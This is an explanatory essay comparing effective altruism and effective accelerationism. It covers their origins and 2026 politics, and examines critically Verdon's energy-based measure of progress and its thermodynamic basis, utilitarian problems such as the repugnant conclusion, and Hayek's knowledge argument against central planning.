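# Effective accelerationism and effective altruism: market evolution or utilitarian planning as a way to steer progress

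## The two movements and what they disagree about

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, counting everyone's welfare equally. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began online in 2022. Its supporters want free markets to speed up the development of technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI). They believe effective altruists are trying to plan the future from the top down, by adding up welfare and steering towards the largest total. They think prices, competition and free experimentation would work better.

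The argument draws on economics, evolutionary theory and ethics, but in practice it is mostly about AI, the main technology that many effective altruists want slowed or restricted.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism dates from 2009, when two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the founding idea as treating charity like a maths problem by asking which causes save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar.

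Some of effective altruism's inspiration dates from 1972, when the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone passing a child drowning in a shallow pond would wade in, even if it ruined their shoes, and that people in rich countries are in much the same position with children whom a cheap bednet would protect from malaria. Singer (2026) says in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that donors guided by charity evaluators such as GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. Singer helped launch the movement and is defending it, and the number of lives saved is a forecast, but the sum gives an idea of the movement's scale.

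During the 2010s EA spread through universities, philanthropy and online communities, with malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare among its main causes, as Scribner (2026) recounts in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Part of the movement then turned to the distant future. Three ideas explain the turn:

- **Expected value** is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. A project with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives (0.01 × 10,000), twice that of a project certain to save 50.
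- **Longtermism** is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then.
- **Existential risk** is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

For someone who accepts all this, even a small cut in the chance of extinction can outweigh a large and certain benefit today. Many effective altruists came to see advanced AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction. Some took jobs at the leading AI companies, and donors began to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy, a large EA-linked funder now named Coefficient Giving, gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

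Critics often treat EA as applied utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. EA's leaders reject this description. MacAskill has argued that utilitarians must always maximise total wellbeing, however much they must sacrifice and by whatever means work best, whereas effective altruists try only to do the most good with the resources they choose to give, without violating anyone's rights. He also leaves open whether wellbeing is the only thing that matters. The distinction is real, but the label still fits some members, including Singer, and much of EA's method, because effective altruists and utilitarians both count people's welfare impartially and compare options by how much good they do in total.

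Those members are fairly similar to one another. A 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum, which Forlini cites, found that 70% were left-leaning, 68.8% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32.4.

### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism" in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. The name is a jab at effective altruism, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic profile of the movement. In July, Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, published a more serious statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

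The two founders of e/acc start from thermodynamics, arguing that the universe favours forms of matter that capture more energy. They describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves those resources to wherever they are useful. On this view, a civilisation advances by trying many things at once and letting the successes grow. In a footnote, they credit the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, the British philosopher behind modern accelerationism. Land described capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and may eventually dispense with human beings. The founders share this view of capitalism as a force but are far more optimistic about where it leads, though they too profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence.

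The movement grew in 2023, partly in reaction to calls for caution. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than a thousand people initially signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen responded to the cautious mood with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* summarises his case as being that regulation had demoralised human ingenuity and that faster development, particularly of AI, was the only viable way forward. In December, *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked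 on quantum computing at Google and had since founded a hardware company, Extropic.

The New Atlantis reports an informal Twitter poll in which effective accelerationists split roughly evenly between left and right. Joining the movement involves little more than adding "e/acc" to an online profile, as Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, did. The accelerationists have no counterpart to EA's pledges, charity evaluators and foundations, and do not think they need them, since investors and customers already decide where money goes.

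### Three meanings of "central planning"

In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord aim their case against planning at "technocratic control" in general. Planners, they argue, work from models far too simple for the system they are steering, and information decays on its way up a hierarchy. Corruption at the top can spoil everything below it, and planners tend to suppress variety because variety is hard to control. EA comes up only once, in a complaint about over-regulation, where the founders mention its "anti-AGI factions". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.)

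The entrepreneur Erik Torenberg broadens the charge in *Reconciling Effective Altruism and E/acc*, writing that EA "is often about top-down central planning and rule by committee". His evidence is that its members scrutinize new projects on internet forums. That may well discourage odd ideas, but a forum has no power to stop anyone from carrying them out. Whether the charge is fair depends on which of three things "central planning" means.

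In economics, planning usually means that a state ministry decides what to produce, where to invest and what to charge, and that private firms may not compete with it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against this kind of planning on the grounds that no planner could gather the necessary facts in one place. EA neither practices it nor campaigns for it. Its donors give voluntarily and can stop when they like, and Torenberg himself describes most effective altruists as libertarian.

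The phrase "utilitarian planning" can also describe a large donor choosing among causes, and EA does plan in this sense. A small staff at a foundation compares causes such as malaria nets and pandemic research, then decides how much each will get. Partners at a venture capital firm, including Andreessen's, plan in the same way when they decide which companies to back. In both cases the plan covers only one budget, and people outside it can ignore the decision and spend their own money differently. Concentrated funding is still a worry, because if one or two funders supply most of the money in a field, few people can correct their mistakes. EA learned about this risk when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, since its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's main donors.

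Lastly, a regulator can limit a technology by requiring tests or licences, or by forbidding some uses. Many effective altruists support such limits on AI, and this is where the accelerationists' case is strongest. Unlike a grant, a law binds people who disagree with it, and a regulator who misjudges the danger can hold back a whole industry. Even so, regulating a technology requires much less knowledge than running an economy. An official who sets a safety test for AI models has to know something about how the models fail, but not how many to build, what they should cost or who should buy them.

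### Speed and direction

The word "accelerate" also obscures the difference between the speed of progress and its direction. Speed is how fast technical ability grows overall, while direction covers which abilities come first, what form they take and who controls them. Two countries could advance equally fast for a decade, one mostly in vaccines and the other mostly in weapons.

Policies can act on the speed of progress, as the pause proposed in March 2023 would have, or on its direction, as a grant for research on making AI systems reliable does. Such a grant may even speed up progress if customers will only buy systems they trust. Effective altruists have backed both kinds of measure, and many are also building AI. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which is critical of both movements, notes that effective altruists often want a slower timeline for AI but still push to develop it.

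The accelerationists want faster progress and would leave its direction to competition. Jezos and bayeslord write in the *Notes* that when a new technology appears, the best course is to let the free market find out what it is good for. They do not object to safety work as such. Bayeslord has said that "reliability engineering is valuable work", and The New Atlantis presents the founders as wanting more people to make concrete plans for new technologies. Such planning is consistent with relying on competition as long as the plans are many and separate. But the founders also have a destination in mind, a civilisation that spreads beyond the solar system and whose minds no longer need biological bodies, and they expect competition to lead there without anyone having to choose it.

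The two sides hardly differ on most technologies. Torenberg observes that effective altruists are accelerationist about nearly everything except AI safety, including self-driving cars, longevity research and nuclear power. He suggests that the camps agree in public on the 95% they share and argue in private about the other 5%, though the percentages are rhetorical and he labels the essay speculative. The philosopher Émile Torres, who dislikes both movements, came to a similar view in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Viewed broadly, Torres writes, the two seem to hold the same position, and their most significant difference is over the existential risk from AGI, which accelerationists rate as very low or nonexistent.

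Effective altruists single out AI for restraint. If they distrusted markets on principle, as the charge of central planning implies, they would presumably want to restrain nuclear power and self-driving cars as well. Much of the quarrel must therefore be about how dangerous AI is, which a general theory of markets cannot settle. Someone could accept everything the accelerationists say about planners and still want limits on AI. The programmer Vitalik Buterin's "defensive acceleration" (d/acc), which favours technologies that protect people and spread power, is one attempt to combine the two positions.

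### The two camps in 2026

The e/acc label has faded. Around the time of Donald Trump's election in 2024, the writer Nadia Asparouhova said in Marketplace's *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* that it had probably peaked in 2023 and given way to broader confidence across the industry. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the movement mostly dead. One reader replied that a movement that mainly wanted an unregulated technology sector would naturally fade once it got one.

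It is doubtful that accelerationism has won. In April 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht wrote in *Failing the Future* that accelerationists were "losing ground". Leicht meant the industry's political wing more than the original posters. Neither side had prevailed in Congress, which had not barred states from regulating AI or passed substantive rules of its own. Leading the Future, a political spending group on the accelerationist side, had targeted Alex Bores, a congressional candidate responsible for New York's AI safety law, but its attacks had brought Bores publicity and donations. Leicht, who wants a more moderate accelerationism to survive, acknowledged that Bores might still lose.

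In September the Trump administration attacked EA by name. Several AI leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had just called for slower AI development. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" lobbying for regulation that would handicap the United States. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a memo by a Trump political adviser circulated in the White House the following week. The adviser accused the movement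 of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named Amodei as one of the people who built its network. Amodei has said he is not a member.

Little of this was e/acc's argument. The memo criticizes effective altruists for counting the interests of foreigners, animals and people not yet born, and doesn't address whether anyone can plan an economy. Sacks came closer, but he was concerned with competition between America and its rivals, not between firms. Critics on the left were making nearly the opposite of the planning charge. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA because it justified hoarding wealth.

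Polls from that autumn suggest a worried public. In a *Politico* survey of 2,064 American adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted development paused, against 31% who wanted it to continue, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Among Trump voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk and 44% backed a pause. Forlini cites the 63% as a sign that fear of AI has grown since the campaign against EA began, but the poll was conducted from September 13 to 15, just as the campaign was starting, so it can't show any change since then. Later surveys asked different questions but had similar results. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% said they were concerned about a threat to human survival, and in the AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's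 *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

None of these figures measures support for EA, since a person can worry about AI without paying any attention to EA. Singer claims that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it, but this excludes everyone unfamiliar with them. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a trend over several years. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

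## What counts as progress: energy and growth or wellbeing

In December 2023, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, about effective altruism. Verdon replied that both movements were trying to do good and that "we're arguing for which loss function we should use", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. In machine learning, a loss function is a formula that scores how far a system's results fall short of what its designers want. Training repeatedly adjusts the system to lower this score, so a badly chosen formula can produce a system that scores well but does the wrong thing.

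Verdon thinks effective altruists chose a bad measure of progress. He described their loss function as a count of "hedons", units of how good people feel and for how long, with suffering counted as negative. He would rather measure a civilisation by the energy it uses.

### Verdon's objections to measuring welfare

Verdon worries about wireheading, stimulating the brain directly to produce pleasure. He argued that if good feelings are the goal, people could reach it with a brain implant or by scrolling TikTok forever. They would feel good for a while, then decay and die because they had stopped producing anything.

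A utilitarian can accept much of this. A civilisation that dies out stops having pleasant experiences, so anyone adding up pleasure over the long run would also count the TikTok future as a failure. A society whose machines keep everyone safe and blissful indefinitely is a harder case. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar one in 1974, when he imagined a machine that could supply any experience a person wanted and asked whether anyone should plug in for life. Refusing to plug in counts against hedonism, the theory that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. It counts much less against theories that include achievement, friendship or getting what one wants. In the comments on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay about e/acc on the forum LessWrong, one reader said that Leonardo da Vinci would refuse a harmless drug that made him happier but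 stopped him working. Another replied that refusing would still serve his satisfaction, which is more than simple pleasure.

Verdon also complained that counting hedons leads people to work on the pain of farmed shrimp, which he thought unproductive. Whether it is depends on how much shrimp suffer, which nobody can measure well. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated a shrimp's capacity for welfare at about 3% of a human's, but its range of estimates ran from zero to slightly more than a human's. Because farmers raise hundreds of billions of shrimp a year, shrimp farming could be trivial or one of the largest problems in the world, depending on which estimate is used. Verdon is therefore right that the measure can depend on a guess.

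His broader complaint is that feelings are subjective. He also distrusts money as a measure because currencies keep changing in value. He said energy is a physical quantity "that cannot be gamed", but immediately softened this to "not many ways to game it".

Verdon's yardstick is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for classifying civilisations by their energy use. As Verdon explained it, a Type I civilisation produces as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, a Type II civilisation harnesses the whole output of the sun, and a Type III civilisation does the same for a galaxy. People now use about 20 trillion watts, roughly one part in nine thousand of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous score:

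K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Humanity scores about 0.73, and each tenfold increase in energy use adds 0.1. The formula has no term for how the energy is used or whom it helps.

### From thermodynamics to the "will of the universe"

Verdon has a further reason for choosing energy. He believes the laws of physics make growth in energy use likely, and that people should go along with it. His argument needs two terms from thermodynamics. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, and entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* the reasoning runs like this:

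1. Matter that receives energy from outside, as Earth does from the sun, rearranges itself in ways that capture more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation, and the founders of e/acc think life began this way.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
3. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up free energy faster. Intelligence helps them find more of it, and firms and markets extend the same process.
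4. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help build civilisations that capture energy on ever larger scales.

Only the last step tells anyone what to do. The others describe nature, so physicists can check them.

### What England's papers prove

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, calculated the least heat that a living thing must give off when it copies itself. A journal published the paper the following year. The result is an inequality:

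Q/T + ΔS ≥ ln(1/p)

Q is the average heat released into the surroundings, T is the temperature in units of energy, ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system, and p is the chance that the process would run backwards in the same amount of time. For a dividing bacterium p is tiny, since two bacteria practically never turn back into one bacterium and some food. The right-hand side is therefore large, so the bacterium has to release a lot of heat.

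England calculated the minimum heat *E. coli* must release to divide, using a division time of 20 minutes and the roughly 600 years that a bond in a protein lasts in water. The bacterium released less than three times that minimum. He was struck by how little it wasted, since releasing half as much heat would bring it close to the physical limit.

A minimum of this kind doesn't show that using more energy is an advantage in nature. Faster growth may require a replicator to give off more heat, but giving off extra heat doesn't make it grow faster. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives England's result another way and notes only that a replicator that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) argues that no general law ties growth and decay rates to heat. Replicators decay into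 waste, not back into the ingredients they grew from, so growth and decay are separate processes.

Dissipative adaptation itself comes from later work. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, started from a formula that the physicist Gavin Crooks had derived in 1999:

probability of a path / probability of the reverse path = e^(Q/kT)

Q is again the heat released, and kT is roughly the energy of a random thermal jolt. A change that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as the same change in reverse. England proposed that an outside source of energy can push matter over a barrier into a new arrangement. If the energy then escapes as heat, it can't push the matter back. These changes accumulate, and over time the matter may look well suited to absorbing energy from that source. In one experiment he cited, researchers put 40 metal beads in oil under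 a strong voltage, and the beads tended to form branching shapes that dissipated energy faster.

England's argument assumes that a great many outcomes are about equally easy to reach. He called this a speculative hypothesis that researchers would have to test in particular systems. He also warned that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards", so dissipation need not keep rising.

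Verdon told Fridman that paths which dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely". Crooks's formula contains an exponential, but it compares the probability of a path with that of its own reverse. A path can be far more likely than its reverse without being more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point, an objection that Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, credits to an anonymous referee. Marsh also describes a simulated chemical system that England helped to study. The system ended up in states less able to absorb work than the ones before them.

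The e/acc premise has some scientific support. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which the *Notes* cite, gives a general argument that matter driven by an outside source should tend towards organised states that reliably absorb and dissipate energy. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* makes a similar argument about structures that release otherwise inaccessible free energy. *The thermodynamic efficiency of coupled chaotic dissipative structures* (2026) cites an earlier, related idea from ecology, Howard Odum's "maximum power principle", which holds that selection should favour systems that increase the overall flow of energy.

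These are only tendencies, and other factors can outweigh them. Baiesi and Maes (2017) showed in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* that extra dissipation makes molecular motors, biological clocks and sensory systems work worse under some conditions. According to the LessWrong essay, the equation in the final version of the paper cited in the *Notes* has four terms, and average dissipation is only one of them. The others include how close an outcome is to equilibrium and how easily the process could reverse. More dissipation makes an outcome more likely only if the other terms are equal, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a planet.

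The essay also points out that the equation requires an outside source of energy. Earth has the sun, but the universe as a whole has no outside source that we know of, so the equation can't show what the universe favours. Even on Earth, sunlight turns into heat with or without life. Mercury has no life and takes in about as much solar energy in total as Earth does. If the aim were to produce entropy, the most effective policy would be to throw matter into black holes, which produce far more of it than any bacterial colony.

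Jeremy England's work helps explain how life can arise without breaking the laws of physics, but it gives no reason to expect large civilisations that use a lot of energy in particular.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics did favour such civilisations, it wouldn't follow that people should help to build them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality often move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The LessWrong essay gives the example that nature killed many infants, and people did not take that as a reason to let them die. A reader of the *Notes* made the same point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

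Verdon replies that resistance is futile. When Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing civilisation to an equation, Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which applies to people whether they believe in it or not. But a country can choose how many power stations to build, unlike someone falling from a roof, who can't choose whether to fall. Entropy will increase whichever number the country picks. If growth were inevitable, e/acc would also have no need to campaign for it.

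Verdon told Fridman that he meant a statistical tendency and that civilisation was not "on stiff rails". That leaves room for choice, but it is inconsistent with the claim that resistance is futile. People can resist a tendency as well as promote it, as they have done by reducing infant mortality.

His better arguments do not depend on thermodynamics. He told Fridman that societies must grow or die, which is a claim about competition. He also said that consciousness is precious and that people alive now have a responsibility to the many future humans a larger civilisation could support. The last two are ethical reasons, and the appeal to future people is close to longtermism. Someone who cares about future people already has a reason, without the physics, to want civilisation to survive and spread, and to ask what those people's lives would be like.

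### Energy burned to no one's benefit

Energy use is also easier to game than Verdon suggests. Oil companies burn off natural gas at wells where it would cost too much to collect and sell. The World Bank estimated the total at about 150 billion cubic metres in 2024, which holds roughly 1% of the energy the world uses in a year. If the companies piped the gas to people's homes, it would release the same energy and keep the residents warm, but a measure that counts only energy would show no improvement. An LED bulb gives the same light as an old-fashioned bulb with about a seventh of the electricity, yet the energy measure would count the switch as a decline.

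Verdon could reply that markets punish waste, and that when people save energy on one use, they spend the savings on another. Both are often true. But then prices separate useful energy use from waste, and prices depend on what people want, which is the subjective element he hoped to remove. The *Notes* have the same weakness. They begin with a universe that favours turning free energy into entropy, but when they describe the founders' goal, civilisation turns it into "utility", a word they never define. One commenter on the LessWrong essay compared counting energy spent to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write.

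Poor countries need far more energy for clinics, refrigeration and clean cooking, but the benefit seems to level off. The environmental scientist Rob Jackson and colleagues compared 140 countries in 2022 and found that most measures of wellbeing, including life expectancy, stopped improving much at some point below 75 gigajoules per person per year. Americans use nearly four times that. The comparison suggests that energy use can rise without much improvement in wellbeing, though it cannot rule out future technologies that turn much more energy into better lives.

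### Growth that serves people

Marc Andreessen wants even more energy than most accelerationists, but he wants it because he thinks it benefits people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) counts growth as progress because it leads to knowledge, vitality and "higher well being". He writes that the machine of markets and technology "serves us". He measures abundance by falling prices, reasoning that every fall leaves buyers with more to spend. He also hopes for a population of 50 billion or more.

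Andreessen and Verdon would judge some futures very differently. Imagine an economy of AI-run firms that uses a hundred times today's energy while the human population shrinks and grows poor. This would be a failure by Andreessen's standard, because the economy no longer serves people, but great progress by Verdon's energy measure. Verdon doesn't expect this future. He told Fridman that people will probably augment themselves with AI and that customers will choose AI systems useful to them, and the *Notes* predict that competition will favour conscious minds over unconscious ones. But if he is wrong, this future would still count as progress by his measure. England's theory doesn't support the prediction about consciousness, a word England avoids as too loaded, according to Nautilus (2016).

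Andreessen values growth for what it does for people, so he disagrees with effective altruists mostly about means. They can ask him whether a particular kind of growth will make lives better, and by his own standard he has to answer. For example, he wants to raise everyone to American energy use and then multiply that by a thousand. If the power came from nuclear plants on Earth, as he proposes, the waste heat would average about 150 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. Earth absorbs only about 240 watts per square metre from the sun, so the added heat would make much of the planet too hot to live on. He could reply that industry will have moved into space by then, but that would still be an argument about people's welfare.

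### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Measuring welfare directly has its own difficulties. Utilitarians need to add up different people's wellbeing, but in the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could prove one person's satisfaction greater than another's. A person's choices can show that she prefers tea to coffee, but not whether she enjoys tea more than her neighbour does.

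Rough comparisons of wellbeing may be enough for many decisions. Surveys of life satisfaction fit reasonably well with a rule that each doubling of income adds about the same amount of wellbeing. A gift of $1,000 doubles the income of someone living on $1,000 a year, but raises the income of someone on $100,000 by 1%, about a seventieth of a doubling. On that rule the poorer person gains about 70 times as much, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing who should get the money. Comparing a doubled income with a saved life, or a person with a shrimp, is much harder. Those comparisons depend heavily on judgement, and a precise-looking total can hide this.

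### The repugnant conclusion

Adding up wellbeing gives stranger results when a choice affects how many people will exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a large population of very happy people with a far larger one whose lives are barely worth living. If 10 billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, their total is 1,000 billion. If 2,000 billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, their total is 2,000 billion, so the second world is better if worlds are ranked by total wellbeing. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

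Ranking worlds by average wellbeing avoids the repugnant conclusion but has consequences at least as bad. If everyone suffered terribly, adding people who suffered slightly less would raise the average and so count as an improvement. Another approach counts a new life as good only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold above zero. But then creating enough people with mildly good lives, just below the threshold, can count as worse than creating a few people in agony. In 2021 a group of 29 scholars, including MacAskill and Ord, argued in a joint statement that a theory should not be ruled out merely because it leads to the repugnant conclusion.

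Accelerationists cannot easily avoid this problem. Andreessen treats a much larger population as a benefit and assumes its members will also be rich. If he had to choose between more people and better lives, he would face Parfit's question too. Measuring progress by energy avoids the question only because it leaves out people's lives, so an uninhabited galaxy full of furnaces would rank above either of Parfit's worlds.

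### Partiality, moral uncertainty and side constraints

The economist Tyler Cowen objects to impartiality itself. In 2022 he asked MacAskill to imagine that aliens were invading Earth to take its resources, and whether he would fight on the human side or first work out whether the aliens would get more happiness from those resources. Cowen thinks nearly everyone would fight, and that they would be right to. If so, people have loyalties that do not depend on total happiness.

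Effective altruists can accept much of this. Someone who gives 10% of her income to the most effective charities can spend the rest on her children without breaking any of the movement's rules. This allows partiality in private life, but it doesn't resolve Cowen's case, where the whole future is at stake and nothing is left over for private loyalties. AI raises the same difficulty. A strict utilitarian, who counts only total welfare, might have to welcome happier machines replacing humanity, a position surprisingly close to Verdon's.

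One response is moral uncertainty, the idea that people unsure which ethical theory is correct should give weight to several. MacAskill and Ord have both worked on this. A simple version multiplies each theory's score for an act by the probability that the theory is right, then adds the results. Suppose someone gives the total view a 10% chance of being right, and it scores an act at 1,000. The other 90% goes to a theory that scores the same act at −10. The sum is 100 − 9 = 91, so the act looks good even though the person thinks it is probably wrong. A theory that assigns enormous values can therefore decide the result even when it is unlikely to be right. Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have suggested an imaginary parliament instead, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain with one another. This limits the influence of extreme theories,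 though nobody has settled the rules for the bargaining.

Side constraints, a term from Nozick, limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, however good the expected result. One example is MacAskill's condition that effective altruists should not violate rights. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he adds that calculations which justify harmful acts by their good consequences are almost never correct in practice. A constraint applies even when a calculation appears to favour breaking it, so it protects people from a bad formula as well as from a bad person. It doesn't determine how much to give to fighting malaria or to AI research, and a group may ignore it when the stakes look high enough.

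Cowen shows that someone can favour growth and accept such limits. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) he argues that a society should pursue the highest rate of economic growth it can sustain, counting leisure and the environment as part of its wealth. He also argues that human rights are nearly absolute and that growth may not override them. Verdon instead relies on competition for protection. He told Fridman that every person, firm and state will act in its own interest, and that rivals must keep one another in check.

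## How markets allocate capital, and the knowledge argument against planning

Accelerationists rely on competition to restrain the powerful, and they also want it to determine where money, machines and workers go. Their case for this rests mostly on an argument Friedrich Hayek made against socialist planning in the 1940s.

### How prices move capital

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained the price mechanism with the example of tin. If a source of tin is lost or someone finds a new use for it, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin can respond to the higher price by using less, without knowing what caused it.

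Suppose the price of tin rises from $30 to $40 a kilogram. For a food company, aluminium cans become cheaper than tin-plated ones once tin passes $35, so it switches. An electronics company has no good replacement for the tin in its solder and keeps buying. The remaining tin goes to the company that would lose more by doing without it, though neither has heard of the other. The food company's order pushes up the price of aluminium, so aluminium users start to economise too.

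The higher price also draws capital into tin mining. Mines that lost money at $30 can make a profit at $40, so their owners reopen old shafts and investors lend them money for new ones. As more tin reaches the market, the price falls and the least efficient mines close. A profit shows that customers will pay more for a product than its materials, labour and machinery would fetch elsewhere. If customers keep paying less than that, the firm makes losses and eventually has to release its workers and machines to others.

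Hayek claimed that prices would lead tens of thousands of people to "move in the right direction" without anyone giving an order. He called this a marvel, but he did not think prices worked perfectly. He wrote that everyone plans and that the dispute is about whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately, as they do in a market. Prices leave out harm to outsiders, such as people downstream of a polluting mine, and reflect a person's needs only as far as that person can pay.

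### Venture capital

A mine owner can look up the price of tin, but someone investing in a new technology has much less to go on, since the product may not exist yet and nobody knows what customers would pay for it. Venture capital funds deal with this by investing in many companies. The investment firm Correlation Ventures looked at more than 21,000 start-up financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that about 65% lost money and only about 4% returned at least ten times the investment.

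A few successes can still cover the losses on many failures. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups, $100 million in all. Thirteen fail and return $1 million each, six return $10 million each, and one returns $200 million. The fund collects $273 million. Without that last start-up's return, it would have collected $73 million and lost $27 million.

The partners who pick the start-ups reason by expected value, much as effective altruists do. A 5% chance of $200 million is worth $10 million, so a $5 million investment can be attractive even though it will probably fail. No one has to know in advance which start-up will succeed, but someone has to be willing to back it. A founder whom one fund rejects can try dozens of others, whereas a ministry with a single list of approved projects would give her one chance. Investors who choose badly also lose control of capital, because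 pension funds and universities stop giving them money.

This correction is slow. A venture fund typically runs for about ten years, so its partners may have raised two more funds before anyone knows how the first one did. Until a start-up earns profits, its value depends on what other investors think of it, and investors copy one another. Unlike Hayek's tin users, who respond to a shortage that already exists, venture capitalists respond to their own forecasts. Competition lets people act on many forecasts at once, which is an advantage, but it doesn't make any one forecast well informed.

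### The socialist calculation debate

The economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument about planning in 1920. He considered an economy in which the state owns every mine, factory and machine. Nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no market prices, even if shoppers still paid for bread and shoes.

Mises thought that planners in this position could not compare different ways of making the same thing. Suppose they need electricity and can build either a dam or a coal plant. The dam takes more concrete but no fuel, while the coal plant needs miners and trains for decades. Engineers can list what each project would use, but they can't add tonnes of concrete to hours of mining to find out which project's inputs are worth less to society. In a market economy, investors multiply each quantity by its price and compare the totals. Mises considered hours of labour as a substitute unit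 but rejected it, because an hour of a surgeon's work isn't equal to an hour of a porter's, and because counting labour ignores the scarcity of materials like ore.

Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that planners could have prices without private owners. Under his scheme, households would still choose their jobs and purchases. A Central Planning Board would set prices for steel, machines and other capital goods. It would tell the managers of state firms to use the cheapest combination of inputs and to expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of steel if warehouses ran out and cut it if steel piled up. Lange thought the board could find workable prices by this kind of trial and error, as markets do. He joked that socialists should put up a statue of Mises for making them face the problem.

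As theory, this answers Mises fairly well. Hayek objected that neither the board nor its managers could have the facts they would need to follow Lange's rules. He distinguished scientific knowledge, which experts can collect, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include the shipper who fills half-empty cargo vessels and the person who knows of a machine standing idle. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can act on it but can't easily write it down. It also disappears when officials compile statistics, because they have to lump together goods that differ in location or quality. And it goes out of date, so even a centre that could collect everything would struggle to react in time, as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out.

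Some knowledge doesn't exist until people compete. Lange's managers were supposed to use the cheapest method, but nobody knows the cheapest way to make shoes until a rival finds it and undersells everyone else. Hayek wrote in 1945 that keeping costs down takes constant struggle, and that an inefficient manager can easily waste the margin on which profits depend. He later called competition a "discovery procedure". A planning board could copy the prices that competition produces, but it could reproduce the discoveries only by letting newcomers try their own methods and letting the losers fail.

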